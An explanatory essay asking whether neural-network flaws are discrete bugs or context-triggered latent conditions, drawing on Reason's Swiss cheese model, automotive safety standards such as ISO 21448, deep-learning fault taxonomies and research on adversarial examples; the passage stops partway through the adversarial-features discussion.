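# Are the flaws of neural networks discrete defects or latent conditions triggered by context?

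## What does the Swiss cheese model say, and what is a hole?

The Swiss cheese model describes how accidents happen in systems with several layers of protection. Each layer is a slice of cheese, each weakness in a layer is a hole, and an accident occurs when a hazard passes through a hole in every slice. James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, developed the model between the late 1980s and 2000, partly from studies of disasters such as Chernobyl and the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*. It is now one of the most popular accident models in fields such as aviation and medicine.

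The Swiss cheese model suggests finding the holes and closing them, which assumes that the holes can be found. In a hospital ward, the difficulty is mostly practical. It goes deeper for a neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots and image recognisers. Nobody writes the rules such a program follows, and its failures tend to appear on odd inputs, in unfamiliar settings, or when a user phrases a request in a way no tester had tried. Those failures might come from separate defects, which engineers could list and remove one at a time, or from conditions that do no harm until some context triggers them. How much inspection, testing and repair can achieve depends a good deal on which explanation is right.

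### Layers, holes and resident pathogens

AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model*, an entry in a US government glossary of patient safety, uses the example of surgery on the wrong side of the body. Precautions include a convention for marking left and right on X-ray images, a protocol for the surgeon to sign the correct site on first meeting the patient, and another for staff to check the records and the mark again in the operating room. Any of these can fail, but the patient is harmed only if they all fail on the same occasion.

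*Human error* (Reason, 2000), the medical article that first presented the model as slices of cheese to a wide readership, counts machines, people and procedures as layers of defence. Many users of the model forget Reason's qualification that holes in real defences, unlike those in cheese, keep opening, shutting and moving. One hole rarely matters, but it becomes dangerous when it lines up with holes in many other layers.

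Holes have two sources in this account. Active failures are slips, mistakes and rule violations by people in direct contact with the patient or the machine, and their effect is immediate and usually brief. For example, the operators at Chernobyl switched off one safety system after another. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers, builders, managers and writers of procedures, and can lie dormant for years before they combine with an active failure and a local trigger. A few of Reason's examples are things an inspector could point to, such as an untrustworthy alarm or an unworkable procedure. Others, such as fatigue, time pressure and understaffing, have no particular location. A latent condition therefore need not be a discrete defect, meaning a fault that someone can name, locate, count and remove without changing the rest of the system.

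Before the Swiss cheese model, Reason compared what he then called latent failures to "resident pathogens" in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990). Such pathogens sit in the body and cause disease only when combined with stress or some other outside factor. He cited an analysis of 180 nuclear industry events reported in 1983 and 1984, which found 387 root causes. Human performance problems made up 52% of these, but operators had initiated only about 8% of the total. Most of the causes lay in maintenance or in managers' decisions.

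Two assumptions in the pathogen comparison matter for neural networks. The first is that the likelihood of an accident depends on the total number of pathogens in the system, which treats them as countable. The second is that specialists can assess the pathogens in advance, "given adequate access and system knowledge", although nobody can foresee all the local triggers. People with access to a conventional plant tend to understand it too, but a neural network's developers can read every number inside it and still know little about what most of those numbers do.

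Reason himself called the terms of the comparison unacceptably vague. He also said the idea would have no value for prevention if investigators could identify latent failures only in hindsight, in relation to one particular accident. It is fair to test any claim about hidden flaws, whether in a ferry company or in software, by asking if those flaws can be identified before an accident.

*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the model's history, partly through interviews. Reason and the nuclear engineer John Wreathall sketched the first version on a paper napkin in a pub in 1987. Wreathall drew the overlapping planes and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, an Australian air-safety official, later proposed the cheese image. Wreathall also recommended replacing "failures" and "errors" with "latent conditions", because a decision can leave a weakness behind without having been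 an error. A neural network could likewise have weaknesses even if its makers all did their jobs properly. Safety engineers use the term "functional insufficiency" for the limitations of a system that works as built but is still dangerous in some situations.

Larouzee and Le Coze report that Nancy Leveson criticized the model for assuming its layers are independent, and Sidney Dekker for encouraging people to check the parts of a system and neglect the whole. Reason conceded that no experiment could refute the model, but replied that he had never meant it as a scientific theory of that kind. If so, we can check whether the habit it encourages, looking for holes and plugging them, works on a given kind of system, but there is little point in asking whether the model is true.

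### What professionals take a hole to be

Investigators who tried to use the model needed to know what counted as a hole. In *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, Shappell and Wiegmann (2000) complained that Reason had never defined the holes, at least not in terms of everyday operations. They responded with a catalogue of causes, from misjudged altitude to poor supervision, which they built from more than 300 naval aviation accidents and refined with other military and civilian data. Such a catalogue helps investigators sort what went wrong, but it is a list of holes that past accidents had already exposed, which is close to the hindsight that Reason worried about.

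Thomas Perneger, a physician and researcher in Geneva, surveyed how people interpret Reason's drawing of the Swiss cheese model (*The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, 2005). He handed out a questionnaire at a conference on quality in health care and posted the same form online. It showed the drawing with the words "hazards" and "losses" hidden. Each question about the drawing had five statements, and respondents ticked all that they thought applied. Of 159 usable forms, Perneger analysed the 85 from respondents who said they were very or quite familiar with the model. He had decided beforehand which statements fitted the model, but he later reclassified two as ambiguous and left them out of the scores.

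| What does a hole represent? | Fits the model, by Perneger's key | Respondents who ticked it |
|---|---|---|
| A weakness in defences against error | yes | 63.5% |
| An opportunity for error | yes | 62.4% |
| A latent error | yes | 32.9% |
| An unsafe act | yes | 20.0% |
| A loss due to an error | no | 5.9% |

Respondents answered an average of 15.3 of the 23 items on the questionnaire correctly, compared with 11.5 expected from guessing. On the five items about the hole, they averaged 2.7, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing. Although they did not agree on what a hole is, 89.4% agreed that plugging one makes the system safer, while only 31.8% chose adding another slice.

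Perneger listed several limits of the survey: the respondents were volunteers, they judged their own familiarity with the model, and nobody had validated the questions. The answer key is also debatable. Perneger held that a hole *is* either a latent error or an unsafe act. Reason's 2000 article describes holes as *arising from* latent conditions and active failures, so a respondent who left "a latent error" unticked may have read Reason closely. The ambiguity would then lie in the concept rather than in the respondents' understanding of it. A hole could be a standing feature of the system, present whether or not anything happens, or a gap that such a feature and the circumstances together produce at a certain moment, and only the first kind could go on a list.

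### Fault, error and failure

Computer engineers have a more exact vocabulary. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system's service deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. Faults can stay dormant until a suitable input activates them, and errors can vanish before anyone notices, for instance when the program overwrites the wrong value. According to Avižienis and colleagues, most of the faults left in large, complex software are elusive ones that only rare combinations of internal state and outside requests activate.

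A well-known bug in binary search shows the whole chain. Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by looking at the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain the item, and repeating. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported that the version he wrote for Java's standard library had contained a mistake for about nine years before it broke somebody's program. The same mistake remained for two decades in a textbook version that its author had proved correct and tested.

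The faulty line computes the midpoint by adding the lowest and highest remaining positions and halving the sum. Suppose the list has 1.5 billion entries and the item is in the upper half. The first step works, but at the second the program adds 750,000,000 and 1,499,999,999, which exceeds 2,147,483,647, the largest value an ordinary Java integer can hold. The sum wraps round to a negative number, the midpoint comes out near minus one billion, and the program stops with an error message because no such position exists. The fault is the line of code, the error is the negative midpoint, and the failure is the crash. If the item had been in the lower half, the search would have succeeded.

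This bug is clearly both a latent condition and a discrete defect. It had no effect until lists of about a billion entries, which Bloch says were inconceivable in the 1980s, became common at companies such as Google. Yet Bloch could name it, point to line 6, and remove it by computing the midpoint as the lowest position plus half the distance to the highest, which gives the same result as before on every list that had worked. So the fact that a flaw stayed hidden until an unusual input arrived is not, by itself, evidence that it was anything other than an ordinary bug.

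### How engineers train a neural network

Bloch could point to line 6 because a person had written it. A neural network is also a program, but most of what determines its behaviour was not written by a person.

A neural network performs a long series of simple calculations. It starts with numbers that encode the input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the pieces of words in a sentence. At each stage, the program multiplies its current numbers by other numbers, adds up the products, and applies a simple operation such as replacing negative results with zero. The last stage produces numbers that encode the answer. The multipliers are the network's parameters, and a large language model (the kind of network inside a chatbot) has billions of them.

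At the start the parameters are random and the output is nonsense. Engineers then supply training data. For an image recogniser this might be photographs with correct labels, and for a language model it is mostly text in which the network has to predict what comes next. After each batch of examples the training program works out a single number, the loss, which is larger the further the network's answers were from the right ones. It then changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

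$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here θ is the set of all parameters, L is the loss, ∇L is the list of slopes that measure how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter, and η is the step size. The program repeats this step many times. Chatbot developers usually then train the model further, using examples of good answers and scores for answers the model has produced.

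To check whether a network has done more than memorise its training data, engineers use a held-out test, in which they keep some of the data out of training and measure how well the network does on it. A good score is evidence about how the network will do on inputs that resemble the training data, but much weaker evidence about other inputs. After training, the parameters normally stay fixed, but a user of a language model can still change the prompt. This is the text the model receives, which may include instructions, documents, earlier conversation and a question. The same parameters can produce very different behaviour under different prompts.

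People decide how to arrange the network's arithmetic, which data and loss to use, and when to stop training. They do not write a rule that a red octagon means "stop". Engineers turn to training largely because nobody knows how to write such rules well enough to cover real photographs or ordinary language.

Suppose that the finished network labels a stop sign as a speed limit. The failure is the wrong label, and the error is presumably some wrong pattern in the intermediate numbers. The fault is harder to identify, and the word "adjudged" in the definition matters here because engineers could judge differently. One might blame certain parameters, though a single procedure set them all together. Another might blame a gap in the training data, or the decision to use the network on that road at all. Further training might correct the mistake, but it would also adjust parameters that the network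 uses for other inputs, so its other answers could change.

### Three claims about the flaws of networks

People who doubt that a network's flaws are discrete may mean any of three things, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

*Flaws are spread over the parameters.* On this view, no small set of numbers inside the network corresponds to Bloch's line 6. A wrong answer results from very many parameters, each of which also contributes to right answers. The claim is about where a flaw is located and how it can be repaired. It would be false of any flaw that an engineer could remove by changing a few parameters without changing anything else the network does.

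*Flaws are scattered over the inputs.* Binary search fails on very long lists with the item far enough along, a set of inputs that one sentence can describe. A network's failures might have no such description, and might lie in countless small patches among inputs that it handles well. This matters mainly for testing, since a tester who finds one failure would learn little about where to look for the next. How failures are spread over the inputs is also independent of how the flaw is spread over the parameters. One wrong entry in a lookup table is a fault in a single place, but the inputs that reach it may have nothing else in common. Conversely, a network trained without photographs taken at night may fail on night scenes generally, an easily described set of inputs, without any particular parameter being at fault.

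*Flaws exist only relative to a context.* A translation model that translates swear words faithfully suits a film subtitler but not a primary school. The parameters are the same in both cases. If many flaws are like this, nobody can identify them all by examining the network alone, however good the instruments, because some depend on uses, prompts and surroundings that people haven't come up with yet. Even Bloch's bug depends slightly on context, since one could argue about whether the line was defective in the 1980s, when no list was long enough to trigger it. But the same one-line repair would have been right then and later. The translation model has no such repair, because a change that suited the school would make the subtitles less faithful.

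## What counts as a defect when nobody wrote a specification?

Whether a program's output is wrong depends on what people wanted the program to do. In conventional software, engineers write this down in a specification, which states the required output for each input the program accepts. A bug is a departure from the specification. The textbook chapter *Quality Assurance Basics* gives the example of a function that takes a date and returns the next one. For 28 February 1900 it should return 1 March, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. A version that returns 29 February has a bug, even if users rarely enter that date, and a programmer can show this from the calendar rule alone.

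Avižienis and colleagues also recognized that a service can fail because its specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. A programmer could then follow the specification exactly and still deliver a system that fails. Even then, the defect is in a written document that somebody can correct.

Developers of a learned model have examples instead of a rule like the one for the date function. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) compares tax software with a program that writes captions for photographs. A tax return is either right or wrong, and nobody would accept software that got 98% of returns right. The caption program's developers had photographs that people had already described, but no rule for what makes a caption good, and the people who rated the results could disagree.

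Some tasks are less vague than this. Nearly everyone would agree on whether a photograph shows a stop sign. But developers don't expect a stop-sign detector to be right about every photograph, so one wrong answer doesn't show that it falls short of what they asked for.

Without a specification, it is also hard to say which part of a system is at fault. The captioning program had three learned components: a detector that listed objects in the picture, a language model that wrote 500 candidate sentences, and a ranker that picked one. It captioned one picture "A blender sitting on top of a cake", though the picture contained no blender. The detector had reported a blender with low confidence, the language model had written an odd sentence about it and placed that sentence 108th out of 500, and the ranker had chosen it anyway. All three did poorly, but none of them broke a requirement.

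For another picture, the program described a teddy bear on top of a computer that was not there. When researchers replaced the detector's output with a perfect list of objects, the caption got worse and included a nonexistent person wearing glasses. In tax software, correcting one component can expose an existing bug in another. Kästner and colleagues note that a learned component may instead have come to compensate for its neighbour's usual mistakes.

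They also concede that ordinary software rarely has the full, formal specification that textbooks describe, and that many specifications exist only in people's heads. But programmers who disagree about a tax calculation can in principle settle the matter by writing the missing specification, whereas nobody knows how to write one for captions.

### Hazards in a car with nothing broken

Car safety engineers needed a way to discuss dangerous behaviour that breaks no specification. Their main standard for electronics, ISO 26262, defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It covers random hardware failures, such as a memory chip wearing out, and systematic failures, such as a programming mistake present in every car of a given model.

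A car that senses its surroundings can be dangerous without any such fault. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers these dangers. The causes it lists include an inability to perceive the environment correctly, a lack of robustness to changes in sensor input, and unexpected decisions by an algorithm. ISO adds that these causes are particularly relevant to systems that use machine learning.

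The two central terms in ISO 21448 are functional insufficiency and triggering condition. A functional insufficiency is a gap in the specification or a technical limit of the system. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the short range of a front radar as an example of a technical limit. A triggering condition is the feature of a situation that turns the insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. Suppose a car's camera works poorly in glare. The insufficiency is there all day, but it becomes dangerous only when the sun is low and somebody is crossing the road in front of the car. A functional insufficiency is close to Reason's latent condition.

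*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a hazard in hands-off driving, a feature intended for motorways. A car is on an ordinary road close to a motorway, and its perception software wrongly places it on the motorway. The car offers to steer, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits another vehicle. ISO 26262 rates hazards by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it, and this one scores too low to need special measures. ISO 21448 still requires an assessment of the remaining risk, because people could get hurt and the driver might not be able to prevent it.

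ISO 21448 also has engineers track driving scenarios rather than defects. They sort the scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone knows about them. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes the method as shrinking the set of unknown hazardous scenarios until no unreasonable risk remains. A team can count the hazardous scenarios it knows about, but the total depends on how finely the team divides them, since rain at night might be counted as one scenario or as fifty.

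In the introduction to ISO 21448, ISO concedes that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults. A camera that cannot cope with glare, for example, is a design mistake present in every car of that model. ISO keeps the two categories apart for a practical reason. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and covers departures from it, whereas an insufficiency can make the intended function itself unsafe and needs different countermeasures.

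Some insufficiencies are discrete defects by any reasonable standard, such as a weak camera that an engineer can identify and replace with a better one. A network that recognises pedestrians poorly in the dark has no such part to replace, and calling its weakness a systematic fault would not make it any easier to locate or remove.

In December 2024 ISO extended both standards to AI with ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. Malfunctions of an AI system still fall under an adapted ISO 26262, and its insufficiencies under an adapted ISO 21448. The new document adds a causal model of how those insufficiencies arise. ISO considers it impossible to set detailed requirements for every product, given the range of applications and the pace of change, so developers have to build a safety argument for each project.

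### From a contract to a failure rate

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, had proposed that ISO/PAS 8800, then in preparation, should refer to a causal model, and he described one in detail. It adapts the chain of fault, error and failure from Avižienis and colleagues. For a pedestrian detector, the chain might run as follows:

1. The training data contain few pictures of people at night. This is the cause.
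2. The trained model generalises poorly to dark scenes. This is the insufficiency.
3. Somebody in dark clothes steps onto an unlit road. This is the triggering condition.
4. The model reports an empty road. This is the error.
5. Later processing, such as a comparison with radar, does not make up for the error, and the car drives on. This is the failure.

The insufficiency replaces the fault in this account, but engineers usually cannot work on it directly. They can address its cause, by adding night pictures and retraining, or try to catch the errors it leads to. For some insufficiencies, Burton's own analysis of a pedestrian detector includes only one of these options. Where false alarms come from a shift between the training data and real use, he lists no measure at the design stage, only a check during operation that flags unfamiliar inputs.

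Burton starts his formal account with a contract, which is the nearest thing to a traditional specification:

$$\forall i \in I.\; A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M_S(i))$$

Here, I is the set of all inputs, and M_S(i) is the system's output for input i. A(i) means that the input meets certain assumptions, for example that the camera is clean and it isn't snowing. G is the guarantee that the output must then satisfy. So the formula requires every input that meets the assumptions to get an output that meets the guarantee. A guarantee such as "detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague, according to Burton, until somebody decides what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance, how much of the person may be hidden, and how many misses in a row the car can tolerate.

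A programmer can call a rare failure a bug because a single counterexample breaks the contract. Bloch's binary search broke its contract on very long lists, even in the years when nobody had lists that long.

For a learned model, Burton considers it impractical to prove the contract for all possible inputs. There are far too many for testers to try, and the developers have no complete specification of the correct outputs to reason from. In most cases the contract is probably also false, since any realistic detector misses somebody sometimes. Burton therefore replaces it with a weaker condition:

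$$\frac{\sum_{i \in I,\, A(i) \land G(i, M_S(i))} P(i)}{\sum_{i \in I,\, A(i)} P(i)} \ge AC$$

P is the input distribution, and P(i) is the probability that input i occurs in use. The denominator adds up the probabilities of all inputs that meet the assumptions. The numerator adds up only those for which the output also meets the guarantee. The fraction is therefore the probability that the system meets the guarantee when the assumptions hold. AC, the acceptance criterion, is the lowest such probability that the developers will tolerate.

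Suppose two cities want to use a pedestrian detector that has to reach 99%. The first column shows how often the detector meets its guarantee in three kinds of conditions, and the other columns show how often those conditions occur in each city. All the figures are invented.

| Conditions | Guarantee met | Share of inputs, dry city | Share of inputs, rainy city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 99.9% | 80% | 50% |
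| Dry night | 99% | 18% | 35% |
| Wet night | 90% | 2% | 15% |

In the dry city the detector passes:

$$0.80 \times 0.999 + 0.18 \times 0.99 + 0.02 \times 0.90 = 0.9954$$

In the rainy city it fails:

$$0.50 \times 0.999 + 0.35 \times 0.99 + 0.15 \times 0.90 = 0.9810$$

The detector has the same parameters in both cities and would make the same mistakes on the same pictures. Only the weighting differs. Under the original contract, the detector would have failed in both cities.

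The makers could also make the detector pass in the rainy city without changing it. If they add "no rain at night" to the assumptions and switch the feature off in those conditions, wet nights drop out of both the numerator and the denominator. The result is 0.846 divided by 0.85, or about 0.995, although the network is still as bad at recognising people on wet nights. Burton counts such restrictions among the legitimate safety measures, and they may well make the road safer, provided that the car can detect rain and somebody else takes over the driving.

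In practice nobody knows the true input distribution of something as complicated as driving. Developers have to work with a measured failure rate, which is the number of test inputs on which the system broke its guarantee, divided by the number of test inputs that met the assumptions:

$$\lambda = \frac{\#\{i : A(i) \land \neg G(i, M_S(i))\}}{\#\{i : A(i)\}}, \qquad 1 - \lambda > AC$$

This formula gives every test input the same weight. If testers photographed 1,000 scenes in each of the three conditions, they could expect about 1, 10 and 100 failures. The success rate would be 96.3% (111 failures in 3,000 scenes), so they would reject a detector that is good enough for the dry city. If they used only daylight pictures, they would approve it even for the rainy city. Burton advises choosing test inputs that reflect the expected distribution, though he accepts that any measured rate remains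 an approximation. Establishing a very low failure rate also takes a great many tests.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) gives an example of such a requirement for a stop-sign detector. Hawkins starts with the number of missed stop signs acceptable per 1,000 miles of driving, then uses this and other factors, such as braking distance, to derive the requirement. The detector must correctly detect the sign in 95% of video frames in which a stop sign is within 80 metres, so missing it in one frame does not by itself break the requirement.

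Hawkins also sets requirements for the data, which are much more like an ordinary specification. All the signs in the pictures must be ones found on UK roads, and the box that a human labeller draws around a sign must contain the whole sign. The pictures in the example came from Germany, so the developers had to find and remove those with irrelevant signs. A foreign sign or a badly drawn box is a discrete defect. But a detector trained on data that meets every requirement can still behave badly, so Hawkins has the trained model tested separately, including in simulated fog.

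### Ordinary bugs in learned systems

Learned systems still have bugs in the usual sense, because people make mistakes when they write the code that loads the data, arranges the network and runs the training. In *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019), Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues examined 1,059 documents from the programming sites GitHub and Stack Overflow and found 149 that described faults specific to deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. Interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners added another 226 reports. The team sorted all 375 into 92 types, then surveyed 21 other developers. For each of 13 of the 15 broader categories in the questionnaire, at least half of these developers had encountered such faults themselves.

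Many of these faults are as discrete as Bloch's. The most common one on the programming sites was a mismatch in the shape of the arrays of numbers that pass through the network. One interviewee had loaded data with the channels (in a photograph, the separate values for red, green and blue) in the wrong position. The program ran without an error message, and the interviewee never understood how. Once somebody notices such a mistake, the correction is clear and right for every input.

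Other entries are harder to call faults. Fourteen reports from the interviews concerned "not enough training data", which has no location, and it isn't obvious how much data would be enough. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) uses the same taxonomy. For one small network that reads handwritten digits, it lists a wrong loss function, a wrong activation function (the simple operation applied after each round of multiplication), a "suboptimal" learning rate (the step size in training) and a "suboptimal" number of passes through the data. A setting is suboptimal only compared with a better one, and there may always be a better one.

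The number of defects also depends on how they are counted. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) compared faulty programs with their repaired versions and recorded a fault type for each thing the repair changed. By that method, the same network would count as having four faults if one programmer got it working by changing four settings, and two if another did so by changing two.

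The sources that Humbatova and colleagues used also favour discrete faults. The researchers took Stack Overflow questions only if they had an accepted answer, to ensure that somebody had solved the problem. This made problems that nobody could trace to a cause less likely to be included. The interviews had no such filter, and they produced four times as many reports about training and training data as the programming sites did. The taxonomy is good evidence that ordinary bugs are common in deep learning, but it cannot show what share of a finished network's failures they cause.

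Some definitions are broad enough to count any unmet requirement as a defect. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) defines a machine learning bug as any imperfection in a machine learning item that causes a mismatch between existing and required conditions, whether in the data, the learning program or the underlying software framework. If developers require 99% and the detector reaches 98.1%, by this definition there is a bug somewhere, so the detector in the rainy city has a bug while the identical detector in the dry city does not. This usage may be harmless, but an engineer who hears that a system has a bug can no longer infer that there is something to find and fix.

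The term "fault" works best for parts of the system that a person can check against a written requirement without knowing how often each input occurs, such as the loading code, the data format, the boxes drawn around road signs, and the chips that run the network. The terms "insufficiency" and "triggering condition" suit a model that people built and trained as intended but that does badly in some circumstances, such as the pedestrian detector on wet nights. How serious that weakness is depends on where and how people use the model.

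Wrong labels partly fit both descriptions. Interviewees told Humbatova and colleagues that wrong labels were common and annoying. Each one is a discrete defect in the dataset, and an annotator can correct it in seconds. But after training, correcting the dataset doesn't change the network. The developers have to retrain it, which may also change its answers on unrelated pictures.

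## Why does a network that passes its tests fail on rare inputs?

A network that scores well on a held-out test still fails on some inputs, and the score does not show which ones. Two explanations account for many of these failures. The first is geometric. A photograph is a point in a space with very many dimensions, where a network that rarely fails can still have a failure very close to nearly every photograph. The second is that many different networks achieve a low loss on the same training data, and some of them behave badly on other inputs.

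### Images that fool a network

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first reported such examples in deep networks. Where training adjusts the parameters to suit the pictures, Szegedy and colleagues kept the parameters fixed and adjusted the picture. Given a picture x and a wrong label l of their choice, they searched for the smallest change r that made the network f answer l:

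$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

Here m is how many numbers the picture contains, and the last condition keeps each of them between 0 and 1. The length of r is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The researchers made AlexNet, a well-known image recogniser of the time, classify randomly chosen pictures as ostriches by changing the pixel values by about 0.0065 on average, which a person can hardly see. The search succeeded for every picture they tried, on every network they studied.

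Random changes do much less harm than adversarial ones. One small network for reading handwritten digits had a test error of 1.64%. Adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel reduced its accuracy on its training pictures to zero. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused an error rate of 5%.

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling would rarely hit, which makes them sound like isolated defects. But the pockets did not seem to be accidents of one training run. When the researchers gave examples that fooled one digit reader to another, the second misread between 2% and 87% of them, depending on the pair. Some examples also fooled networks trained on separate pictures. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that linear classifiers, which just add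 up weighted pixel values, have the same problem, so depth is not the cause.

### The distance to the nearest error

Geometry explains why errors can be rare yet close to a given picture. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, so it is a point x₀ in a space of n = 150,528 dimensions. We can make a noisy copy by adding independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to each number. Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat near x₀ and lies at distance d, and let u be the unit vector pointing straight at it.

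A noisy copy x₀ + σz lands on the wrong side if the noise moves it further than d in the direction u, that is, if σ(u·z) > d. The quantity u·z is a weighted sum of independent normal variables, and the squares of the weights add up to 1. Such a sum is itself a standard normal variable, however many dimensions there are. The share μ of noisy copies that fail is therefore

$$\mu = P(\sigma\, u\cdot z > d) = \Phi(-d/\sigma), \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

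where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. If 1% of the copies fail, then d is about 2.33σ.

A typical noisy copy is much further from x₀ than the nearest error is. Its squared distance from x₀ is σ² times the sum of n squared standard normal variables, each of which averages 1, so its distance is close to σ√n, or 388σ for this picture. The nearest error is therefore about 167 times closer, even though 99% of the copies cause no error. The noise spreads the change over 150,528 directions and moves a copy only about σ in any one of them. Someone who knows the direction u can make the whole change along it and reach an error after only 2.33σ.

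Making failures rarer does not push the boundary back very far:

| Share of noisy copies that fail | Distance to the nearest error | How many times closer than a typical copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33σ | 167 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72σ | 104 |
| 1 in 1 million | 4.75σ | 82 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 6.00σ | 65 |

The formula comes from *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), which also tests how well it fits real networks, whose boundaries are not flat. For each test picture, the team found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then searched for the nearest error. For most pictures, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. One network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda picture "miniature poodle". Those copies were about 31 units from the original. The formula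 predicted that the nearest poodle error would be 0.246 units away, and the search found one at 0.189. For another wrong label, "indri", there was an error at only 0.024, so the formula gives the scale of the distance but not its exact value.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality does not assume a flat boundary. If the set of errors, whatever its shape, contains a share μ of the noisy copies (less than half), then at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The errors are farthest away when the boundary is flat, and scattering them in pockets would only bring them closer. However, the theorem only covers distances from noisy copies. Ford and colleagues' measurements are still the evidence for the distance from the clean picture.

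Their results also count against the idea that errors lie in separate pockets. When they plotted flat slices through the space of images, an error they had found with random noise and one they had found by adversarial search lay in the same connected region, with the adversarial one nearer to the clean picture. In slices like these, the panda sits close to the border of an error region, so a repair would have to move that border rather than close isolated pockets.

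Engineers can partly change which inputs a network fails on through adversarial training, in which they generate adversarial examples during training and teach the network their correct labels. Training a network this way on small pictures made it more resistant to attack and to random noise, but its accuracy on pictures with severely altered contrast fell from 85.7% to 55.3%.

### Twenty million tests without an error

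In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to tell which of two spheres a point was on. The spheres had the same centre in 500 dimensions and radii of 1 and 1.3, so the right answer was known for every point. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million test points, but a search restricted to the spheres still found errors. The nearest error to a random point on the inner sphere was on average 0.18 away, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

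For this task the researchers proved a limit that applies to any model. If a share μ of the inner sphere is wrong, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 500 dimensions and one error per ten million points, the largest possible margin is about 0.23. Rearranging the errors cannot increase it, so a developer who wanted a larger margin would have to make errors rarer.

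Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose decisions depended on 500 coefficients, and they could work out exactly which ones were faulty. The network was right everywhere if and only if every coefficient lay between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 were outside that range. They again found no errors in 20 million test points, and they estimated the true error rate at about 10⁻²⁰. On a typical point, the coefficients that were too high and those that were too low offset each other.

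Well over half of a network's adjustable numbers can be wrong without any practical test showing it. In this case an engineer could list the wrong ones, but only because the task has an exact specification and the network is simple enough to calculate the permitted range. The flaws were also avoidable, since training on 50 million points put all 500 coefficients inside the range. But when the researchers started from a faultless setting and trained on a million points, the average loss fell while coefficients drifted out of range, and after 1,000 steps errors could be found. The loss depends on how confident the network is on average, so it can fall even as the network becomes wrong on some inputs.

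Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that this geometry probably does not fully explain adversarial examples in practice, because real data may have more structure. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) provides some evidence for this, using an artificial visual task with practically unlimited training data. The network's ordinary test errors were mostly close to the true boundary between classes, where people also find the pictures difficult, but adversarial errors turned up almost everywhere. When the search for adversarial examples was limited to pictures the task might produce, 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared, and most of those left were near the true boundary.

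That result is reassuring about accidents but less so about attackers, who can use any picture they like. But ordinary processing that nobody designed to fool a network can also produce pictures the network handles badly. Ford and colleagues trained an image recogniser with noisy pictures and tested it on heavily noisy photographs, of which it labelled 57% correctly. When such photographs were saved as ordinary JPEG files, which look almost the same to a person, it labelled 10% correctly.

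### Bugs, features or artefacts?

Geometry shows how close an error must be, but not why the boundary runs where it does. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the cause lies in the data. They defined a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst small change δ that an attacker could make:

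$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Training lowers the loss by using whatever predicts the label. If photographs of cats tend to contain some faint texture, the network comes to depend on that texture as well as on the cat's ears. An attacker can then erase or reverse the texture with an invisible change, which could not remove the ears.

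To test this, the researchers trained an ordinary classifier, then altered each training picture very slightly until the classifier gave it a different label, and saved the picture under that label. A picture labeled "cat" might still look exactly like a dog. They then trained a new network from scratch on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

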